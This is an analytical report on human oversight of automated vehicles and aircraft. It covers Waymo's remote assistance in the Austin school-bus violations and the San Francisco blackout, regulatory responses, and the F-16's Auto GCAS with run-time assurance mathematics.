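
The Austin school district proposed a much broader intervention. It had documented 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stop operating at common pick-up and drop-off times, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator to the company (Topka, 2025). Waymo declined because it believed its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The updates did not stop the illegal passes. By the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, the district had counted 23 incidents, some of them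 after the recall (Education Week, 2026). Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes a further one on 25 March.

In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported violations had occurred after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the inquiry will also examine the causes of the later violations. Those causes matter for judging remote assistance, because nobody has said publicly how many of these violations followed an agent's answer.

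Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what evidence should make a company suspend a service when its software is known to break traffic law. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used the school buses' online tracking data to keep the cars away from them. He also suggests a system like penalty points on a driver's licence, which would force a suspension after repeated violations. This seems sensible because it would set the threshold for suspension in advance instead of leaving the company to choose it while its own revenue is at stake.

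Koopman's rough estimate that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers' deserves more caution. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, as five did that January morning, so a fair comparison requires the number of violations per encounter for both groups. Koopman wrote before the NTSB published its account and does not discuss the agent's error. He expected the board's final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened. The board has so far published only the preliminary account and has not determined a probable cause.

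### Is advice a form of control?

Waymo insists that advising a car differs from controlling it. Ryan McNamara, its head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejects the comparison between its remote agents and aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end. He also says the cars do not rely on the agents to avoid collisions.

This argument is persuasive because a car that can brake by itself is much less vulnerable to a slow connection than one driven remotely. The design also limits what an intruder could do. Aurora says that neither its staff nor outsiders can steer its trucks from a distance.

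The Markey report counters that these cars depend on people, because many of them pull over when they cannot reach an agent in time. This shows that the service depends on agents, but safety depends on them only if the car cannot stop safely by itself. The report's stronger evidence is the Austin error. The agent could not brake or steer the car, but still determined whether it stayed stopped or drove on. Advice that can release a car from a safe stop is as critical to safety as many driving decisions, and regulators have good reason to hold it to a similar standard.

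The senator's office also asked whether the Austin agent had an American driving licence and whether network delay had made the picture outdated. It criticizes Waymo for employing agents abroad who hold only local licences. Neither the licence nor the delay seems a likely explanation here. The agent worked in Michigan, so hiring only in the United States would not have prevented the mistake. The Michigan centre is also one of those with the shorter delay, and the stop arms were still out when the car passed.

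### What the companies declined to say

The seven companies would not tell Markey how often remote sessions occur or how often a person's input changes the car's plan. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material, because most of them resolve themselves. That is a fair objection to the first figure but not to the second, which counts only sessions where a person's input changed the plan. Waymo also said the figures would reveal its engineering progress to competitors.

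May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, said that its rate changes too quickly for past results to be a guide and that companies measure it in different ways. A common definition would solve the second problem. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. The kind of help its cars need has therefore changed, but the total number of remote interactions could have risen or fallen.

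The senator also asked for every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported none. Waymo treated the information as confidential in a letter dated 17 February, five weeks after the Austin error. The public learned of the agent's "No" answer when the NTSB published its account on 3 March.

### Why the number of cars per agent says little

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, according to its February figures, which is too few to drive the cars remotely for most of their journeys. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Each week the fleet drove more than 4 million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides, so even if agents were never idle, they spent at most about 11 seconds per mile, or 106 seconds per ride.

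The same 70 agents could be supporting very different services. Suppose two fleets each drive 4 million miles a week, and agents in both give one wrong answer in 10,000. Cars in the first fleet need an answer every 2.5 miles, and each answer takes 20 seconds. Cars in the second need one every 50 miles, and each takes 400 seconds. These rates are illustrative, since Waymo has not published its own.

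| | Frequent, short requests | Rare, long requests |
|---|---|---|
| Agents busy on average | 53 | 53 |
| Answers per week | 1,600,000 | 80,000 |
| Wrong answers per week | 160 | 8 |
| Average wait for the next agent to finish, if all 70 are busy | 0.3 seconds | 6 seconds |

The two fleets have the same ratio and workload, but the first receives 20 times as many wrong answers. The second copes worse with a surge in requests, because each one occupies an agent for nearly seven minutes. Agents in both fleets are busy 76% of the time, above the 70% at which Cummings and Mitchell found reports of markedly worse performance. Adding staff would reduce each agent's workload and shorten any queue, but it would not by itself correct a misleading question or a habit of answering too quickly.

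A regulator would need error rates for each type of request, and above all for answers that set a stationary car moving, because the total number of errors doesn't show how serious they were. A wrong answer about a school bus's stop arm puts children at risk, whereas one about a dirty seat leads only to a cleaning visit.

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, disclosed more about remote assistance than its rivals do now. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said in November 2023 that remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time. At that rate, one fully occupied agent could have served 25 to 50 cars on average. The company said it had about one agent for every 15 to 20 cars, which implies that agents were busy 30% to 80% of the time. These figures show how much spare capacity the agents had, but not how often their answers were wrong.

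Waymo's fleet has grown since February. It had reached roughly 4,000 cars by October and should grow fivefold in 14 months, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 467 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need proportionally fewer because its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves. But the remaining requests might well be harder, take longer to handle and lead to more mistakes.

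### Rules on supervisors and ratios

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, but some companies have specific obligations. Zoox says that it follows California's training requirements for remote staff and that its federal exemption, which expressly permits remote guidance, imposes training and reporting duties.

China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis in designated areas. Under such a rule, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Inspectors can easily check the ratio, and it guarantees plenty of spare staff when many cars request help at once. But it is costly and gives companies little incentive to build cars that need less help. It also would have made no difference in Austin, where an agent was available.

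Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving defines the supervisor's role but does not set a ratio of supervisors to vehicles. A "technical supervisor" must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The vehicle must also be able to reach a fallback state by itself. The law makes clear who has to decide, but a supervisor who misreads a camera image can approve the wrong manoeuvre as easily as a remote adviser can give the wrong answer.

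Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places the responsibility on a company. It creates licences for operators of journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge, and leaves the detailed duties to later regulations. The government has aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027. The United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026 relies on the manufacturer's safety case and audits. Unlike a fixed ratio, both approaches could take account of request rates, handling times and errors, but only if the licensing authority or the auditor insists on seeing them.

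## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars sent requests to remote agents to confirm that they could cross. Demand was correlated because the same outage led many cars to send requests at once, and the requests arrived faster than the agents could answer them. Many cars stood at intersections until they received a reply.

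Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may still send an agent a confirmation request and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

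### The afternoon of 20 December

Most of the detail comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) gave its account on 30 January. The city replied on 13 February in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also gives the views of the police, fire and emergency departments.

Some traffic signals had failed by noon. Firefighters set out for the substation at 2:18 p.m. The first unit arrived two minutes later and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic to make room for the units behind it. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling cars because its own buildings had lost power. Around the same time, city dispatchers started calling the company's hotline for first responders.

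Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals until about 5 p.m., when requests for confirmation rose well above normal. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff asked Waymo at 5:28 to move the car and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

At 5:32 firefighters left for another fire, near Grant Avenue. The city immediately messaged autonomous-vehicle companies to avoid the area, and did so again five minutes later. But a Waymo car blocked Grant Avenue completely and held up a fire unit. Dispatchers called the hotline at 5:43 to have the car removed, and one of them was still on hold at 5:53.

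Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking cars or calling them back to its depots. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Reports of obstruction peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Suspending service prevents new trips but doesn't move cars already stuck. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

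### How many agents the blackout required

Waymo has not published how often its cars asked for help or how long the answers took, so the rates in this illustration are assumptions. The company had 829 cars in the outage area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Suppose they were all there at once, each asked for confirmation every five minutes, and each answer took an agent 30 seconds. The cars would send 166 requests a minute, and the offered load would be

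829 × 0.5 / 5 ≈ 83 agents.

Two months later, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for its whole fleet. At that ratio, 829 cars would ordinarily have about 19 agents. A staffing calculation based on the ordinary request rate, such as one using the Erlang formula, would not have predicted the problem, because the blackout changed that rate.

If 70 agents faced 166 requests a minute, they would fall behind by 26 a minute, and after an hour about 1,550 requests would be waiting. The queue could not get that long with only 829 cars, because a waiting car makes no new requests. The rate of new requests would therefore fall as the queue grew.

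The queue reaches a steady length when the moving cars make requests as fast as the agents answer them. Suppose each car makes its next request five minutes after it receives an answer. Ten moving cars then make two requests a minute, which is as many as one agent can answer, so each agent keeps ten cars moving. The rest of the fleet stands still, either getting help from an agent or waiting in the queue.

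| Agents available | Cars moving | Cars being answered | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 700 | 70 | 59 | 25 seconds |
| 40 | 400 | 40 | 389 | 4.9 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 20 | 609 | 15 minutes |

With 70 agents, the delay would be tolerable, but those agents also serve other cities, so requests from Phoenix may join the same queue. The result is also sensitive to the assumed request rate. If each car requested help every two and a half minutes, 70 agents would keep only 350 cars moving, and the average wait would be almost three minutes. The cap on the backlog therefore does little to help a city, because the queue stops growing only once enough cars are standing in the street.

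The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have to free particular cars before others can move. He speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause compounding delays that exceed those from understaffing alone. Waymo later told city supervisors that it had introduced a form of triage, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

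### What the records can show

Waymo logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area, which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Together they lasted at least 53 hours. In over 96% of them the car ended up driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. The county authority mistook stops for cars when it described "over 1500" stalled robotaxis in its summary.

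The 96% figure measures how the stops ended but not how long they lasted. A car that blocked an intersection for half an hour and then drove away counts as resolved. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. It had at first also withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports, and released it three weeks later.

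The count may also overstate the problem. Waymo points out that the count includes stops caused by congestion or by other drivers, and that some of the cars its staff retrieved were parked out of traffic. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers received 3,978 calls, about 40% more than usual, but the large majority were unrelated to autonomous vehicles. The city acknowledges in its filing that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the outage. It also expects its records to understate the problem, because staff were dealing with the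 emergency and had little time to write reports. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city found at least four such incidents.

A shortage of agents cannot explain the car at the substation, which was in the way at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge that Waymo describes.

The hotline should have offered a second way to get help. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the backup failed at the same time as the main system. Waymo had been warned on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes during another emergency without getting an effective response. It dealt with that problem only after the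 mayor sent a text message.

### When stopping is the hazard

A passenger can usually sit in a stopped robotaxi for an hour at little risk, but if the car is blocking an ambulance, the patient waiting for it may need help sooner. The car's grace period therefore depends on who else needs the road, and the car may have no information about them.

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the text of the state's new rules, defines a minimal risk condition in the usual way, as a stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and does not mention blocking an ambulance. The definition leaves open where a car may stop. Smith has argued for four years that the engineering standard behind such definitions should set a minimum requirement for an acceptable fallback state.

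Smith also questions how to classify a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, until an agent replies. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as level 4, meaning that the car can reach a fallback state without human help. Smith thinks level 3, in which a person must take over when the system reaches its limits, might suit such a car better. His argument is persuasive for the cars that stood in intersections, because they needed a prompt human answer to behave safely.

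Requiring every car to clear the road would create a different danger. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped at first and then dragged her 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. It dragged her while pulling over, a manoeuvre meant to take a car out of traffic after a collision. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) withdrew Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the dragging.

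Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, but the Waymo car on Grant Avenue should have moved. A fixed rule to always stay or always move would be wrong in one of these cases, because the right choice depends on the surroundings, such as whether a person is under the car or a fire engine is behind it. A remote agent might supply that information, but may take too long to reply in a blackout.

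### Fewer questions from the cars

Waymo's main remedy is a new way to mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests about dark traffic signals. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests, so that staff can respond sooner.

If each car in the illustration requested help every 50 minutes instead of every five, the load would fall from 83 agents to about eight. Hiring more agents could hardly achieve as much, and they would have little to do on most days.

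The change also removes a chance for a person to intervene. Whether that is safe depends on how often agents had stopped a car from making a mistake, which Waymo has not disclosed. If they had prevented a wrong move at one dark signal in a thousand, removing the checks would have led to about seven wrong moves over that day's 7,000 crossings. Some would have been harmless, but one might have caused a collision. Agents also make mistakes, as one did in Austin, and removing the checks prevents those. If agents almost always confirmed what the car already intended to do, Waymo was right to drop most of the checks.

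Marking a region also concentrates responsibility, because one wrong label could affect every car in the area, for example by causing cars to treat some working signals as dark. A car that detects a lit signal should obey it regardless of the label, and tests of the new feature should include that case.

Neither measure provides more help in an emergency that doesn't involve traffic lights. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of drone operators' capacity, says the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures. The supervisors asked Waymo when it would increase its capacity, but the company declined to answer.

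### California's emergency rules

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, partly to implement a 2024 law. The rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message.

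The rule on calls, which took effect on 1 July, addresses a real failure and should require few staff. The 31 calls in December, including time on hold, took up about half of one person's time over five hours. If the calls had come independently of one another, four people reserved for the hotline could have answered over 99% of them without a wait. Those four would have to stay on the hotline even while hundreds of cars were waiting for agents.

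However, a quick answer does not always get the road cleared quickly. In the ambulance case, city staff made their request at 5:28 and were still asking for an arrival time 27 minutes later. The rules help more here by requiring companies to give first responders access to manual override systems, so that they can move a car themselves. But this shifts work to the people who are busiest in an emergency, and city officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the company already relied on first responders too much.

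The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and a car may take much longer to leave. A car that is waiting for an agent or stuck behind another car cannot comply. The city's messages about Grant Avenue did not keep the street clear in December. The new rules give such messages more force, because the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate them. They should work best for a single burning building. If officials closed a third of the city, several hundred cars would have to leave through the same congested streets.

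Companies must now report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, but a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Over 96% of the stops in December would not qualify, because the cars eventually drove on. A company could leave hundreds of cars waiting 20 minutes for advice and have no immobilizations to report. Waymo's stoppage reports to the utilities commission would include those waits, but the company normally treats the reports as confidential. The city has asked the commission to make them public.

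It has also asked for emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and for joint exercises to test them. Such an exercise could measure how long a company takes to clear its cars when most of them need help, which neither the 30-second rule nor the two-minute rule covers.

### Later mass stoppages

Many robotaxis have since stopped together for other reasons. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Baidu Apollo Go cars halted on busy roads in Wuhan, China. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports no injuries, though local media said some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some people were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the city's driverless fleet at more than 1,000, so roughly a tenth may have stopped.

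The column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which caused the cars to stop in place as a fallback. It also reports several rear-end collisions and says that the emergency buttons in the cars brought no effective help. This account is not an official finding, but if it is correct, extra agents would have made no difference because the cars could not reach them. The column describes a draft national standard that would require cars to handle such a loss with their own systems instead of relying on remote assistance. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China restored authorizations for robotaxis in July after suspending them for several months.

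On 4 July, crowds leaving a fireworks display in San Francisco trapped dozens of Waymo cars in traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that the blockages lasted for hours. An electric car uses energy while it waits, so even a car that has stopped safely can eventually run out of power and become unable to respond to an agent's advice. The blackout update would not have helped, since the problem was gridlock.

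Flooding caused further stoppages on 18 November. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but a car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere. The company paused the service at about 11 a.m. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes several incidents in which cars blocked intersections before the pause. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that when forecasters predicted another storm the following week, Waymo stopped the service at 4 a.m. on the Monday, before the worst of the weather.

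The DMV has also used its new power to limit a fleet's size, area or operating conditions without revoking the whole permit. In November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and a second incident, a day later, involved highway patrol vehicles. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem. The DMV could use the same power to limit the number of cars in a city to what a company has shown it can clear in an emergency.

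Pausing service before a storm is probably the most effective measure Waymo has taken, because a car in a depot needs no agent and blocks no road. But it depends on advance warning, which blackouts and earthquakes don't give. After the blackout, Koopman argued that regulators should require robotaxi companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

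## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in F-16 aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes control of an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. This reverses the roles in the robotaxi cases, where a person intervenes when a machine is driving. People oversee Auto GCAS's interventions in advance, by setting the limits within which the software may act.

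A training flight over Arizona in May 2016 illustrates why the intervention has to be automatic. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for him to recover, and an automatic voice in the cockpit told him to pull up. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

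The student had an attentive instructor supervising only him, but that supervisor could only talk to him. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's account for the US Air Force, says the student was less than four seconds from death. The MIT merging model allows a remote supervisor five to eight seconds just to take over. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) had already concluded that warnings alone could not cut crash rates much further, and that the system would have to fly the aircraft itself.

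### Finding the last safe moment

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. It calculates this path from the aircraft's position and velocity and compares it with a digital terrain map on board. The recovery always consists of rolling until the wings are level, then pulling up at 5g. The software starts this manoeuvre only when the predicted path would no longer clear the terrain by a set buffer, and continues it until the aircraft is clear.

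Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, so a system that reacted to every dive would interrupt normal flying. Auto GCAS tests the recovery path instead of the current course, so it can leave the pilot alone until almost the last moment. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, its first save came during a steep strafing attack, when it pulled the aircraft up a split second before it would have hit the ground.

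Engineers still had to decide how late the software should act. They defined "time available" as the time left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated the timing and their anxiety. From the results, the engineers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up before the time available fell below 1.5 seconds, so an intervention after that point does not count as a nuisance. In the Arizona dive, which averaged more than 900 feet per second, 1.5 seconds corresponds to at least 1,350 feet of height.

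Using a single manoeuvre reduces the computing load and lets engineers check the manoeuvre thoroughly in advance. Pilots also recognize it, because they would do the same. Less powerful aircraft may be unable to climb over a ridge ahead, so experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft evaluate three or more manoeuvres. These versions can wait to act until only one manoeuvre remains possible.

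### Why preventing crashes comes third

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not interfering. To do no harm, the software must not make the aircraft uncontrollable. It also must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow to complete the avoidance manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it needs has failed. To avoid interfering, it must not act during landings or hinder low flying, combat manoeuvres or close formation flying.

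Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or switch the system off. They can also choose between a normal mode and a "min" mode, which shrinks the safety buffers for low-level flight and gives less protection.

The ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who said that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb when no collision threatens, would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The pilots' blog Fighter Sweep reports that the older system, which only gave warnings, had produced nuisance alarms and false commands to pull up. Suppose one design prevents 98% of ground collisions but annoys pilots enough that they switch it off half the time, while another prevents 90% and stays on. If the danger is the same on every flight, the first prevents 49% of collisions and the second 90%.

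The off switch also creates a risk that better software cannot remove. A pilot chooses the mode before knowing whether he will lose consciousness, and he cannot change it while unconscious.

### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS uses run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted mechanism checks a more capable controller during operation. In the version called the Simplex architecture, a primary controller normally operates the system, a backup controller can perform a safe recovery, and a monitor switches between them. In the F-16, the pilot is the primary controller, and the backup controller performs the roll and pull-up.

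The switch can be written as

u = u_b if h(x) ≤ ε, and u = u_des otherwise.

Here x is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and u is the command sent to its controls. The primary controller requests u_des, and the backup would send u_b. The function h(x) measures the safety margin, which is zero when only an immediate recovery can still work. The small positive number ε makes the switch happen slightly before that. (Hobbs and colleagues print the inequality the other way round in one example, but their explanation requires this version.)

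The margin has to account for the maneuvers the machine can still make. A car heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. Engineers therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from the safe set, the smaller group of states from which the machine can keep following the rules indefinitely.

A recovery must also end in a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of such states the backup set, the mathematical counterpart of a fallback state. For example, a car might stand still in a safe place, or an aeroplane might circle at a safe height. In a proof about collisions, a robotaxi that stops safely but blocks an ambulance, as happened in San Francisco, would count as a success.

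Simplex is attractive mainly because the proof does not depend on the primary controller, which could be an expert pilot, an unconscious student or a neural network that nobody fully understands. Engineers can change that controller without rechecking the backup, provided the machine's physical behaviour stays the same.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

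v²/(2b) = 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres,

where v is the speed and b the braking rate. A Simplex switch can leave the driver in control until the obstacle is 33.3 metres away, and must then brake fully. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers another 10 metres first, so the switch must act at 43.3 metres.

Such a switch is abrupt. The car goes from no intervention to maximum braking, and near the boundary it may flip back and forth between the two, which wears out parts. A safety filter can intervene more gradually by changing the requested command only as much as necessary. At each moment it solves this problem:

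choose u from U to minimize ‖u − u_des‖²,
subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first line keeps the command as close as possible to the request by minimizing ‖u − u_des‖, the size of the difference between them. The second is the barrier condition, which limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. For the car, ignoring the brake delay, the symbols mean the following.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
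|---|---|---|
| x | State of the machine | Distance d to the obstacle, and speed v |
| u_des | Requested command | Acceleration the driver wants |
| u | Command the filter sends | Acceleration the car carries out |
| U | Commands the hardware can carry out | From −6 m/s² to the car's maximum acceleration |
| f(x), g(x) | Model of motion: x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u | d falls at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u |
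| h(x) | Safety margin | d − v²/12 |
| L_f h(x) | Rate of change of h when u is zero | −v |
| L_g h(x) | Further change in that rate per unit of u | −v/6 |
| α | An increasing function that is zero at zero | 0.5 × h, with 0.5 per second as the designer's choice |

Putting these into the barrier condition gives

u ≤ 3h/v − 6.

At 20 metres per second and 73.3 metres from the obstacle, the margin h is 40 metres and the limit on u is zero, so the driver may hold the speed but not accelerate. At the same speed but 53.3 metres away, the car must brake at 3 metres per second squared or more. If the driver is already braking at 4 metres per second squared, the filter changes nothing. At 33.3 metres, the filter requires full braking, as the Simplex switch would.

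When the margin h reaches zero, α(h) is also zero, so the condition prevents h from falling further. The car can always comply, because the first two terms cancel under full braking. If the margin starts positive, it therefore never becomes negative. A value above 0.5 would make the filter act later and more sharply, so a designer has to choose between frequent and sudden interruptions for drivers.

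### Where the proof fails

The proof applies to the modelled car, and a real car may differ. Suppose the system starts full braking at 33.3 metres but the model contains one of these errors.

| Error | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| The road is slippery and braking is only 4 m/s² | 11.5 m/s |
| The brakes respond half a second late | 11.0 m/s |
| The obstacle is 5 metres nearer than the map shows | 7.7 m/s |

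Engineers can guard against such errors by requiring the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within stated bounds. To cover all three at once, the system would have to act at 65 metres, almost twice the original distance, and would interrupt many drivers who were about to brake anyway. In an F-16, the equivalent is a larger buffer above the terrain, which would cause more false fly-ups and tempt more pilots to turn the system off.

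Sensor faults are worse because they can make the recovery itself dangerous. With a faulty navigation unit, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks that its components are still sending signals and that the data are plausible. If it detects a failure, it does not intervene. A conscious pilot can fly on without it, but an unconscious pilot is left unprotected.

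On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared off the island's east coast. The pilot had reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, and Taiwan asked the United States to speed up installation. But a former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming the loss on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes data from the same mission computer and could not have worked if the computer had failed.

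The proof also doesn't cover hazards outside the model. A system that only avoids terrain may climb into the path of another aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory has developed a second system for mid-air collisions and a combined one that avoids both terrain and other aircraft. A combined system makes better decisions but costs much more to develop. Separate monitors that deal with the most urgent danger first are easier to check, but an aircraft might then leave its permitted airspace to avoid a hill.

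Run-time assurance avoids the kind of queue that trapped robotaxis in San Francisco. Each aircraft carries its own system, so a hundred pilots in trouble at once would not compete for a supervisor. The remaining risk of simultaneous failure comes from what the aircraft share. If they all use the same terrain data, an error in the data for one place affects every aircraft that flies over it.

### The record in service

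Shapiro reports that flight tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If those were independent trials under realistic conditions, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 560 fly-ups fails. The results are strong evidence that the manoeuvre works once it begins, but weaker evidence that the system begins it whenever it should, particularly with faults or terrain that the testers did not include.

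The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in autumn 2014, as Doby (2014) announced in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*. By 2016 more than 600 aircraft had it, and the Arizona student was the fourth confirmed save. Later totals differ slightly, probably because the sources date from different times. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, while *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force had expected the system to save ten lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s.

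These saves are unusually good evidence that the system prevents deaths, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed. Still, it is not certain that every saved pilot would have. In December 2025 another Taiwanese pilot passed out, and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. NOWnews reports that he woke after repeated calls from his wingman and flew home safely without Auto GCAS. If the system had been on board and had intervened before he woke, he might have been counted as a save.

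The laboratory also estimates that ground collisions cause 75% of F-16 deaths and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of them. If both estimates are right, the system could prevent about 73% of all F-16 deaths. The actual reduction also depends on how many aircraft have it and whether pilots keep it on.

Comparing ground collisions per flying hour before and after installation would be a better test than counting saves. Leaving out flying hours once obscured the case for the system. The Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s on the basis of accident data, and in 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study he received did not account for flying hours. When he added them, the case became clear. A count of saves also omits flying hours, as well as needless fly-ups and crashes the system failed to prevent, so it cannot give the rate of either error.

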